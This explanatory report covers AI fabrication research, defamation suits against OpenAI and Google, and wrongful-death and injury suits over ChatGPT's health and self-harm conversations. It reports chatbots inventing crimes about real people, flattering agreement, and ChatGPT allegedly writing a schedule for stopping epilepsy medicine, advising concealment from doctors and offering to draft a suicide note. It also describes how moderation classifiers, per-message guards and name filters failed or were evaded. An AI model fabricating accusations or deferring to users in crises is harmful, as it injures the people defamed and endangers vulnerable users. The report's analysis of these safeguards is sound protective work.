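The microbe figures come from *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, which asked 57 models about 200 invented species names. The prompt explicitly allowed the models to answer "NA" for an unknown species, but 33.6% of replies across all models classified the invented microbe anyway. A program that always answered "NA" would have a perfect score, so a low rate doesn't show that a model gives correct answers about real microbes. That may be why the small GPT-5-nano did better than the full GPT-5.

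In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, models had to explain the causes of errors in radiation treatment. Such an explanation contains many statements that can be wrong, so it offers far more opportunities for fabrication than a one-word classification. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a fabrication rate more than five times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the Nature version of the argument about guessing, o4-mini answered slightly more SimpleQA questions correctly than GPT-5-mini because it attempted almost every question. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often abstained. Comparing the models on accuracy alone would therefore favor o4-mini, even though it fabricated more.

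All the models named in these tests came out in 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't show how often models from 2026 fabricate. They also don't measure the harm a fabrication does. SimpleQA, for example, would count a wrong birthday and an invented criminal conviction as one error each.

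## False accusations against real people: Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google

In May 2023, ChatGPT generated text for a journalist that falsely accused the American radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation (communicating a false statement that damages someone's reputation) and lost in May 2025. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed a similar suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck against Google to go ahead.

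Companies have tried to deal with their models' false accusations by warning readers that an answer may be wrong, correcting a falsehood after someone complains, and stopping the model from writing about a person at all. The results have been mixed. OpenAI relied heavily on its warnings to readers in Walters. Starbuck's case against Google relies on the complaints he made to the company.

### The lawsuit that ChatGPT invented

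Fred Riehl, a journalist for AmmoLand.com, was researching a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. He already had a copy of the complaint. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the ruling, he pasted parts of it into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and couldn't read the document, but when Riehl kept trying, it wrote a summary anyway.

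This time ChatGPT had no text to work from. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), it described a case called *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which the foundation's founder accused Walters, its supposed treasurer and chief financial officer, of taking its money and manipulating bank statements to hide this. It also supplied the full text of a complaint. There was no such case, and Walters had never held either post.

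Riehl didn't believe the accusation. According to the law blogger Eric Goldman in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters sued in June 2023. In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case continue without giving reasons. Both sides then gathered evidence, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

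Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's output that way. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that ChatGPT could make mistakes. A comment from AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes her as noting that ChatGPT had also told him it couldn't open the link and had no information about the period when the real complaint was filed.

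Cason also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. Walters had not shown what precautions a reasonable publisher would have taken, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that invents false statements about people. Cason replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it was.

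She also held that Walters had to meet a higher standard because he was a public figure on gun rights. In the United States, public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. His lawyers had objected that no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation existed until ChatGPT invented one. The objection has some force, since it seems odd to treat an invented scandal about someone's finances as part of a debate over guns. But it didn't change the outcome, because Cason had found no negligence either.

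Walters had also admitted that the answer did him no harm. He couldn't claim punitive damages, partly because Georgia law required him to ask for a correction first and he hadn't. Because Walters's case had so many weaknesses, the ruling provides little guidance on whether warnings would have protected OpenAI if Riehl had believed the story and Walters had lost his job.

### Starbuck's complaints to Google

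Starbuck's account of his dealings with Google is very different. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court had to assume for the time being that the facts he alleged were true:

| Date | Starbuck's account |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | He learns that Google's chatbot Bard has falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He asks for a correction in a post on X that tags Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacts him the same day |
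| February 2024 | He complains on X again. The employee writes that she tried to help him without success and has resigned |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | He sends letters that reach Google's legal department |
| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's AI products produce the 22 statements in his claim |
| 22 October 2025 | He sues |

Among other things, Google's products allegedly generated statements that Starbuck had been convicted of assault, that at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, and that he had shot a man in the leg. The output also referred to an ex-wife who doesn't exist and, Starbuck alleges, cited made-up sources for its claims. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

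The statements from 2023 are only background to the claim. Google had merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, more than a year before the first of the 22 statements, though Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the suit as being about Bard.

Google argued that Starbuck hadn't shown who received the statements about him. He had mentioned his children, his colleagues, and two people who had approached him about things they had read, but named none of them. He also alleged that Google's AI had produced text saying it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to rely on this text while arguing that the AI constantly made false statements about him.

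Adams answered that she could not dismiss an allegation just because it was unlikely. On the evidence so far, the AI might have kept track of its users and counted correctly. But a chatbot usually has no access to other people's conversations, so such an exact number is probably another fabrication. Google's records should settle the question.

The dispute over actual malice raised a similar problem, because a model's description of its own design is also generated text and can be as false as the accusations. Starbuck alleged that the AI had admitted it was deliberately built to be biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google suggested that someone had used manipulative prompts to get this answer. Adams called Starbuck's theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before seeing evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this decision.

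The letters to Google's lawyers are better evidence, because they might show that people at the company knew about the problem before the 22 statements appeared. Neither side had given the court copies, so Adams didn't know which falsehoods the letters covered, but she accepted that they might have identified the same accusations. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people responsible for the AI's output acted with malice, and showing that somebody at Google had received a letter won't be enough.

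Google also argued that Tennessee law applied and required Starbuck to allege actual harm. Adams found that Starbuck's account of emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, was enough under either state's law, so she didn't need to decide which applied.

Her refusal to dismiss the suit does not decide whether Google is liable. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh explains that Delaware judges ask at this stage only whether the alleged facts are conceivable, whereas federal judges ask whether they are plausible. Google had also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory. There seems to have been no further ruling in the case. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot but dropped that case.

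### Warnings to readers

Cason treated OpenAI's warnings both as a reason for readers not to take an answer as fact and as evidence that the company had taken care. Walters's lawyers argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI, because a company that constantly warns of false answers must know that it is spreading them. They compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it anyway.

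Goldman thinks the suits would have little future if disclaimers were enough to defeat them. Google cited *Walters*, hoping for a similar result, but Adams wouldn't consider Google's warnings yet because she had no evidence of what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. A warning in the terms of use could therefore carry different legal weight from one shown beside the accusation.

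Walters's case doesn't show that warnings change what people believe, because Riehl had other reasons for doubt. He had the real complaint and knew the organisation.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (2026) describes *Murray v. Alphabet*, a suit by a Utah man who alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, invented sex-crime accusations against him. According to his complaint, strangers confronted him in shops, clients left, and his house cleaners' mother told others in town that he was a sex offender. Some people allegedly refused to believe his denials because Google had presented the information. These claims have not been tested at trial, but they show how an accusation might spread to people who never saw the original page or any warning on it.

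Some experimental evidence suggests that warnings help. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues had 419 people rate the accuracy of answers, some of which contained fabricated details. A warning about possible inaccuracies made people better at recognising the fabrications without making them significantly more suspicious of genuine answers. But the participants had been asked to judge accuracy, and people looking up a new neighbour usually aren't thinking about that. The experiment also couldn't show whether people start to ignore a warning after seeing it hundreds of times.

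Regulators can require clearer warnings without deciding whether the warnings work. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek because it thought the company's chatbot did not warn users clearly enough about fabricated answers. It closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. This was a consumer protection case, meant to help people who use the chatbot rather than people in Murray's position.

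### Correcting a falsehood after a complaint

A newspaper can delete an article containing a false accusation from its website and publish a correction, but a language model usually has no stored sentence to delete. Its answer depends on billions of parameters, the wording of the question and some chance, so the same false association can produce a different accusation each time.

A filter that blocks one accusation can miss others against the same person. Of the 22 statements on Starbuck's list, four put him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and nine accuse him of some form of sexual misconduct, with varying victims and circumstances. If Google had blocked any sentence about a conviction for assault in 2001, the filter would have missed the statement that he had pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment after a shooting, because it involves a different crime and event and uses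 almost none of the same words.

Developers can also train a model to give the right answer to a question it got wrong. This may not change its answers when the question is worded differently, and developers have to test for the problem again whenever they release a new model. If the product writes its answers from search results, retraining may not address the cause, since the model could be misreading the pages it retrieves.

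James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his allegations. In May 2025, Google allegedly stated that he was serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article did not contain that claim. In June 2026, an AI Overview allegedly repeated the claim, this time placing him in Butner, North Carolina. The summaries may have confused Keene with Larry Hall, the convicted kidnapper he befriended in prison for the FBI, who is serving a life sentence.

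A judge allowed part of Keene's suit to proceed in September 2026. In October, Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that false statements had continued until at least late September, long after he told Google about them. Google had not yet responded to it. If he is right, Google either did nothing when he reported the statements or tried a correction that didn't cover the later answers. Keene would see the same result in both cases, but doing nothing would be much more damaging to Google in court.

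A grounding check might work better than deleting one statement at a time. After a complaint, the company could require a supporting document about Keene for any answer that accuses Keene of a crime. This would cover new variants of the accusation and still allow reports of a real conviction. But the program would have to identify correctly who each document is about, and the AI Overview may have failed to do that.

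#### A complaint under European data protection law

European law offers another way to demand a correction. In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a story that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

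The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway, requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. Holmen therefore didn't have to prove, as an American public figure would, that a reader had believed the story or that OpenAI had acted with malice. noyb argued that a notice about possible mistakes doesn't excuse a company from the duty to keep personal data accurate.

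By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer repeated the story. noyb maintained that the false information might still be in the model. People outside OpenAI can't easily check this, because a correct answer drawn from a web page doesn't show what the model would have written without it. The complaint asked the authority to order changes to the model and impose a fine. It states noyb's position, and regulators could reject the idea that a model contains inaccurate personal data merely because it sometimes generates a false sentence.

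### Blocking a person's name

An earlier noyb complaint shows why a company might block a name instead. In 2024, a public figure asked OpenAI to correct or erase a wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block the date in answers to prompts with his name only by blocking everything else about him too.

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain and David Faber. OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and within days ChatGPT could write the name again.

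At least two of the other blocks were probably deliberate. Hood, an Australian local politician, threatened to sue after ChatGPT said he was among those imprisoned over a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, an American law professor, and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Blocking their names would have stopped ChatGPT from repeating these stories in any wording that named them.

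It also stopped ChatGPT from writing anything true about them. A resident of Hood's town could not have got an answer about his record in office, and a law student could not have got a summary of Turley's published work. This loss might be small for a little-known person with an unusual name, but Starbuck campaigns publicly against companies' diversity policies and might not want a chatbot to stop mentioning him.

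People who share a blocked name also lose access, since a filter that matches letters blocks every David Mayer. A teacher would have had trouble using ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a pupil with that name. ChatGPT would also have stopped for both an American journalist and an accountant named David Faber, although at most one of them could be the person whose complaint led to the block.

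People could also exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, then at Scale AI, showed that putting "David Mayer" in faint text in an image could make ChatGPT stop when it processed the image. A blocked name on a web page might similarly stop ChatGPT from summarizing the page for a user.

Even a perfectly reliable name filter might not prevent the accusation. If someone asks about the mayor of a named town, the model can write that "the mayor" went to prison without using his name. The filter also protects only people who have already complained or whose problem the company has found itself. OpenAI had no reason to block Walters's name before Riehl asked ChatGPT his question.

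### Inventions, confusions and overstated summaries

Walters and Murray both complained of accusations that appeared in no source. In June 2026, Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI summaries that allegedly exaggerated the contents of real documents. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts his two suits as the eighth and ninth in America over allegedly defamatory AI output, and the first to concern this kind of error.

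The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had accused Grybniak of selling crypto tokens in an unregistered and fraudulent offering. A federal court ruled that he had broken the registration rules but left the fraud accusations undecided because the facts were in dispute. He then settled without admitting or denying those accusations and agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty.

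Google's AI allegedly wrote that federal court rulings had held Grybniak responsible for misrepresentations and deceptive conduct. Grok, the chatbot on X, allegedly wrote that both the SEC and a federal court had found securities fraud. Volokh considers the part about the SEC quite true and the part about the court apparently wrong. Grybniak alleges that both products kept making the error after he told the companies about it.

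Journalists make similar mistakes, and Volokh notes that newspapers often face suits of this kind. Bar and Bench's report on Walters's case, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, wrongly says he sued because ChatGPT had named him as a plaintiff, when his complaint was that it had named him as the defendant.

Grounding checks would have different chances of catching these errors:

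| Alleged error | Example | What a grounding check would need to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation with no source | *Murray v. Alphabet* | No document supports it |
| Facts about someone else | *Battle v. Microsoft*, which concerned two men with similar names | The supporting document is about another person |
| Accusation reported as a finding | Grybniak's suits | The document contains the accusation but no such ruling |

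Grybniak's case would be the hardest of the three for a checker that mainly compares wording. The SEC's press release contains the words "fraudulent", "material misrepresentations" and "the Court granted", so a false summary could look well supported. A better checker would have to identify who made each statement and what the court decided. Readers may also find an overstated summary with a link to a government website more convincing than a complete invention.

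### Who should pay for a false accusation

The strongest point in OpenAI's favour was that nobody was misled. Riehl had received several warnings and quickly found out the truth, and Walters suffered no loss. If a company had to pay for every false sentence in cases like this, it might have to withdraw its model or block large numbers of names. Cason similarly wrote that Walters's theory would prevent OpenAI from operating a language model at all, however careful it was.

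However, the person falsely accused never agreed to the chatbot's terms of use and may never have seen its warnings. The company chose to release the product and earns money from it. It can also test corrections across thousands of differently worded questions, while the accused person may learn of a false statement only when a stranger mentions it.

An amicus brief in *Walters*, described in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, urged the court to reject both sides' all-or-nothing positions. One possible compromise is to give more weight to the difference between a first mistake and one that continues after a complaint. Adams noted that refusing to retract a false statement can be evidence of actual malice, and Starbuck, Keene and Grybniak all allege that errors continued after they complained.

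It is less clear how much a company knows after receiving a complaint. If Starbuck's letters mentioned only the Capitol riot, Google's staff did not know in advance that Gemini would invent a shooting, but they might have known that it kept inventing crimes about him. *Walters* suggests that general knowledge of fabrication isn't enough to prove malice. The most important question in *Starbuck* may be whether knowledge of repeated fabrications about one person is enough.

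Courts will also have to decide what reasonable care requires. Goldman objects that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry's standard and so will usually meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to. But Cason relied on OpenAI's expert because Walters offered no evidence of his own. A better-prepared plaintiff could ask why the company did not look up an alleged court case before displaying it, or run a probe for invented details. OpenAI could reply that even a good probe misses many fabrications and wrongly flags many true statements, and the judge or jury could then consider actual error rates.

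Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* advises plaintiffs' lawyers to collect evidence of harm, readers' reliance on the statement, repeated errors and notice to the company. Murray alleges that people believed the accusations and that he lost clients as a result. If the court treats him as a private individual, he may have to prove only negligence, so his suit could test a company's precautions more directly than a suit by a radio host or a political activist.

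## ChatGPT in conversations about health and self-harm

Several families suing OpenAI say that ChatGPT's text about health or suicide became dangerous over weeks or months of conversation. Such harm is harder to find than a false accusation, which can appear in a single sentence that a program can check in isolation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, survived a blocked artery in his lungs. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 after reducing her epilepsy medicine. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is responsible for any of this, and most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the people suing.

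### Replies that look harmless one at a time

Wan had had epilepsy since she was 14 and took lamotrigine to prevent seizures. According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), Amazon told her in November 2025 that she would lose her job, and she worried that the drug affected her speech and might hurt her chances of finding another job. By January she was discussing with ChatGPT how to stop taking it.

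Wan's parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, wrote a day-by-day schedule that took her dose to zero in about 25 days without a doctor's approval. ChatGPT also allegedly advised her not to mention the reduction at a medical appointment. As the dose fell, she described confusion, lost time and feelings like those of earlier seizures. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she had expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times, Mint reports. She reportedly died the day after her last message, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

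Three of the alleged replies show why a check on single messages might have found nothing:

| Alleged reply | Read by itself | Read with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for declining a blood test | Patients may decline tests | The test could have revealed her falling drug level |
| A suggestion that her doctors' advice reflected "risk aversion" | Doctors are often cautious | She was about to go against that advice alone |
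| Reassurance about a headache | Most headaches are harmless | She was at the end of the reduction and had described possible seizures |

A guard model that looks for encouragement of suicide would have had little to flag, because nothing in these reports suggests that Wan wanted to harm herself. The schedule was probably the easiest part to catch. A grounding check could have compared it with official guidance on the drug, or OpenAI could have forbidden its models to write any plan for stopping a prescription medicine.

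OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older model and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. It withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, the day after her reported death. When her parents sued, the company had not yet responded in court.

Winters's July 2026 suit also concerns reassurance. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he therefore delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Business Standard mentions recurring dizziness among his symptoms. Dizziness usually has a minor cause, so one reassuring answer would often be right. The same answer becomes riskier each time the dizziness returns, and a program that processes only the latest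 message can't account for that. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is not a substitute for professional medical care.

### Adding up weak signs

Judging a whole conversation can help because many weak signs together may be strong evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in serious danger, and a certain kind of worrying message is three times as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. If each message counts as separate evidence, then after n of them:

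odds of danger = (1 / 9,999) × 3ⁿ

| Worrying messages | Probability that the user is in danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 40% |
| 10 | 86% |

A check that takes earlier messages into account might alert someone at the eighth or tenth message, but one that starts afresh with every message never gets past the first row, however long the conversation lasts.

Real messages are not independent evidence, though. A novelist working on a chapter about suicide could send ten worrying messages in an hour, and the tenth would add almost nothing to the first nine. A program that multiplied the odds as above would soon calculate that the novelist was almost certainly in danger. It would have to check for changes as well as count messages, for example whether a user moves from general questions to personal plans, or reports new symptoms after following the previous advice.

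### What OpenAI's system allegedly flagged

In the Raine case, the alleged failure came mostly after detection. Detection only scores a message, so a company can detect a crisis accurately and still not intervene effectively. To intervene, the product might withhold an answer, end the conversation or bring in a person.

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and later confided in it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. His parents sued on 26 August 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers, includes these figures from OpenAI's moderation system:

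| Measure | Figure in the complaint |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with a score above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged with a score above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged per week in December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged per week by April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Score for the last photograph he uploaded | 0% |

His parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although the company could have done so or sent the messages to human reviewers. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a suicide note.

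If the figures are right, even a cautious rule that acted only on scores above 90% would have been triggered 23 times. The rise from two or three flags a week to more than twenty was also a warning, and a program could have detected it by counting. The photograph showed preparations for suicide, and the lawyers argue that months of earlier messages made its meaning plain. The image check missed it completely, perhaps because it analyzed the picture without the conversation.

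The complaint says that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time, but it takes the photograph's score from the Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. The lawyers may therefore have calculated some of the scores after his death. OpenAI's records should show what the company knew at the time. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's claim that the API detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but signs of suicidal thinking are so rare in ChatGPT messages that a program that never flagged anything would be even more accurate.

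OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI also accused him of misusing the product, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The company's lawyers say he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't judge how well either side's quotations represent them.

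Both sides' numbers could be correct. ChatGPT may have referred Raine to help more than 100 times and also continued conversations in which the moderation system had flagged hundreds of messages. The complaint counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Raine, but some of those were presumably part of the referrals. If Raine disguised his intentions, that might excuse a check of a single message for missing them, but it is a weaker excuse if other messages had already revealed them.

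The lawyers also blame OpenAI's written instructions for its models. They allege that in May 2024 the company dropped its rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm, and instead told it never to "change or quit the conversation" on the subject. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The original complaint alleged reckless indifference, but the amended version accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

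The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm. This would stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous information, but it would also cut off someone who may have nobody else to talk to. A product could instead withhold the information and continue the conversation, as OpenAI trained its models to do. The case depends partly on how often that training failed.

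A California court has since consolidated the Raine case with eleven others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original motion concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. More families later sued, and in December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described them as still finding out whether they can hold OpenAI legally responsible.

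### Long conversations and agreeable models

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, it said, a chatbot might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block text because they rated it as less serious than it was.

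Part of the problem may be that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After weeks of sympathetic agreement, it will most likely keep agreeing. Developers who test a model only with single questions won't see this. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions. The model responded safely 100% of the time when testers asked single questions and 73.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. The longer test may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole drop, but the perfect score on single questions did not predict the score on longer conversations.

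Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Business Standard describes two studies from 2026 that are relevant to this problem.

The first, published in Science in March, examined 11 models and found that they endorsed a user's position 49% more often than people did. For example, if people sided with the user in 40 of 100 cases, the models would do so in about 60. Among the study's 2,405 participants, sycophantic answers could make people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or try to settle a disagreement. Few tests of chatbots measure such effects on people. But disagreements with other people are quite different from decisions about medicine or suicide, and the findings don't show how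 a person in crisis would respond.

The second study, published in Nature in April, looked at five models trained to sound warmer. They did worse on several tasks, including medical knowledge, and were more likely to endorse false beliefs. Training a chatbot to be warmer could therefore make its health advice less reliable, though a company that trained for both warmth and accuracy might avoid some of the loss. The study didn't measure what readers did with the models' answers. Neither study shows what caused any death, including Wan's and Raine's.

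### OpenAI's controls

When the Raines sued, OpenAI already referred users to crisis lines and had people review some conversations. It has since added the other controls in this table, but it has published few measurements of their effects:

| Control | What triggers it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of earlier messages | Signs of risk that build up over time | Safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, according to OpenAI |
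| Transfer to another model | A sensitive conversation | No separate figure |
| Age estimation | Patterns in how someone uses the account | No known public figure |
| Notice to a parent | Signs of danger on a teenager's linked account | No known public figure |
| Notice to a trusted contact | Detection by software, then a trained reviewer | No known public figure |
| Referral to a crisis line | A user expresses suicidal intent | No known public figure for whether people call |
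| Human review | Signs that a user plans to harm others | No known public figure |

#### Summaries of the conversation

The summaries most resemble the check with a memory. They give the model notes on earlier messages that matter for safety, which it can use to interpret a new message. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, people had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

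The improvements of 39% and 52% are hard to interpret without the starting points. If they are increases in the share of safe responses, the model previously responded safely in less than 72% of the self-harm cases, because a 39% increase from a higher share would pass 100%. OpenAI probably chose difficult cases, so these results don't show the failure rate in ordinary use, but they do suggest that a recent model still failed often in hard conversations when it lacked the earlier context.

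The summaries are also generated text, and they can be wrong. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary wrongly described the novelist as suicidal, the mistake might affect later answers without the novelist knowing why.

#### Transfer to another model

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In October 2025, it reported that it was moving such conversations from other models to safer ones. It also reported a 65 to 80% reduction in poor responses, but it had updated its default model too, so the figure doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

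The Wan suit points to a possible gap in this control. Her parents allege that GPT-4o was still writing the replies in January 2026, months after the transfers began. If so, the software may not have classified a conversation about a plan to stop epilepsy medicine as sensitive.

#### Age estimation and notices to other people

In January 2026, ChatGPT began estimating users' ages from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when the user is active. Users who are probably under 18 according to the estimate get ChatGPT's stricter settings for teenagers, and adults who are misclassified can prove their age. This helps with teenagers who lie about their age or never mention it. But Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT's memory had already recorded that he was 16.

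In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can send parents safety notices about a teenager's use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Such a notice might have reached the Raines months before their son died. But a parent has to set up the controls, and a teenager may be able to avoid them by opening a second account. A notice could also make things worse for a teenager whose parent is the reason for their distress.

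Adults have had a voluntary version since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate a friend, relative or carer, whom the company may notify if its software and trained reviewers find signs of serious danger. Users consent in advance, which makes the feature easier to defend than a notice they never agreed to, but the people who most need it may be the least likely to sign up. It came too late for Wan, and because it is meant for people at risk of harming themselves, a plan to stop taking medicine might not have triggered it.

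#### Crisis lines and human reviewers

ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain and to findahelpline.com elsewhere. An unneeded referral does the user very little harm, so OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms. But if ChatGPT did direct Raine to help more than 100 times, his case also shows that repeating a referral may not be enough.

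OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when its software detects a user planning to harm others, and it may tell the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat. In August 2025 the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

#### Tests by people outside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures measure the quality of responses, and better responses don't necessarily mean that more people get help. The best-known outside test of chatbots came before most of these controls. In 2025, a team at the research organisation RAND asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, which experts had ranked by risk. According to Fortune (2025), the chatbots regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions, but their responses varied on high-risk questions that were slightly less direct.

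The test used single questions, so it couldn't have revealed the weakness that OpenAI described the same week. To find it, outside researchers would have to run conversations of hundreds of messages, with the memory feature on, and publish how often the safeguards failed at each length. OpenAI has developed its own tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

### What the law requires of companion chatbots

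California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service. ChatGPT may well fall under the definition because it remembers users and many confide in it, but OpenAI could argue that it is a general-purpose tool.

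To offer a companion chatbot, an operator must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The operator must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, repeat this and suggest a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

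The law would have done little for Wan or Winters, because its protocol covers suicide and self-harm, not medical advice. Its effect in a case like Raine's would depend on how courts read it. The duty is to prevent harmful content, and a crisis referral is only one part of that, so a chatbot that gave a referral and then the dangerous information would probably not comply. If courts did accept a referral as enough, OpenAI could point to more than 100 of them. The reports that the law requires count referrals, not failures, so a high number could mean that a chatbot detects danger well or that many of its users are in danger.

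A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users of any age that they are not talking to a person. Utah has rules for chatbots that offer mental health support, including limits on selling what users disclose.

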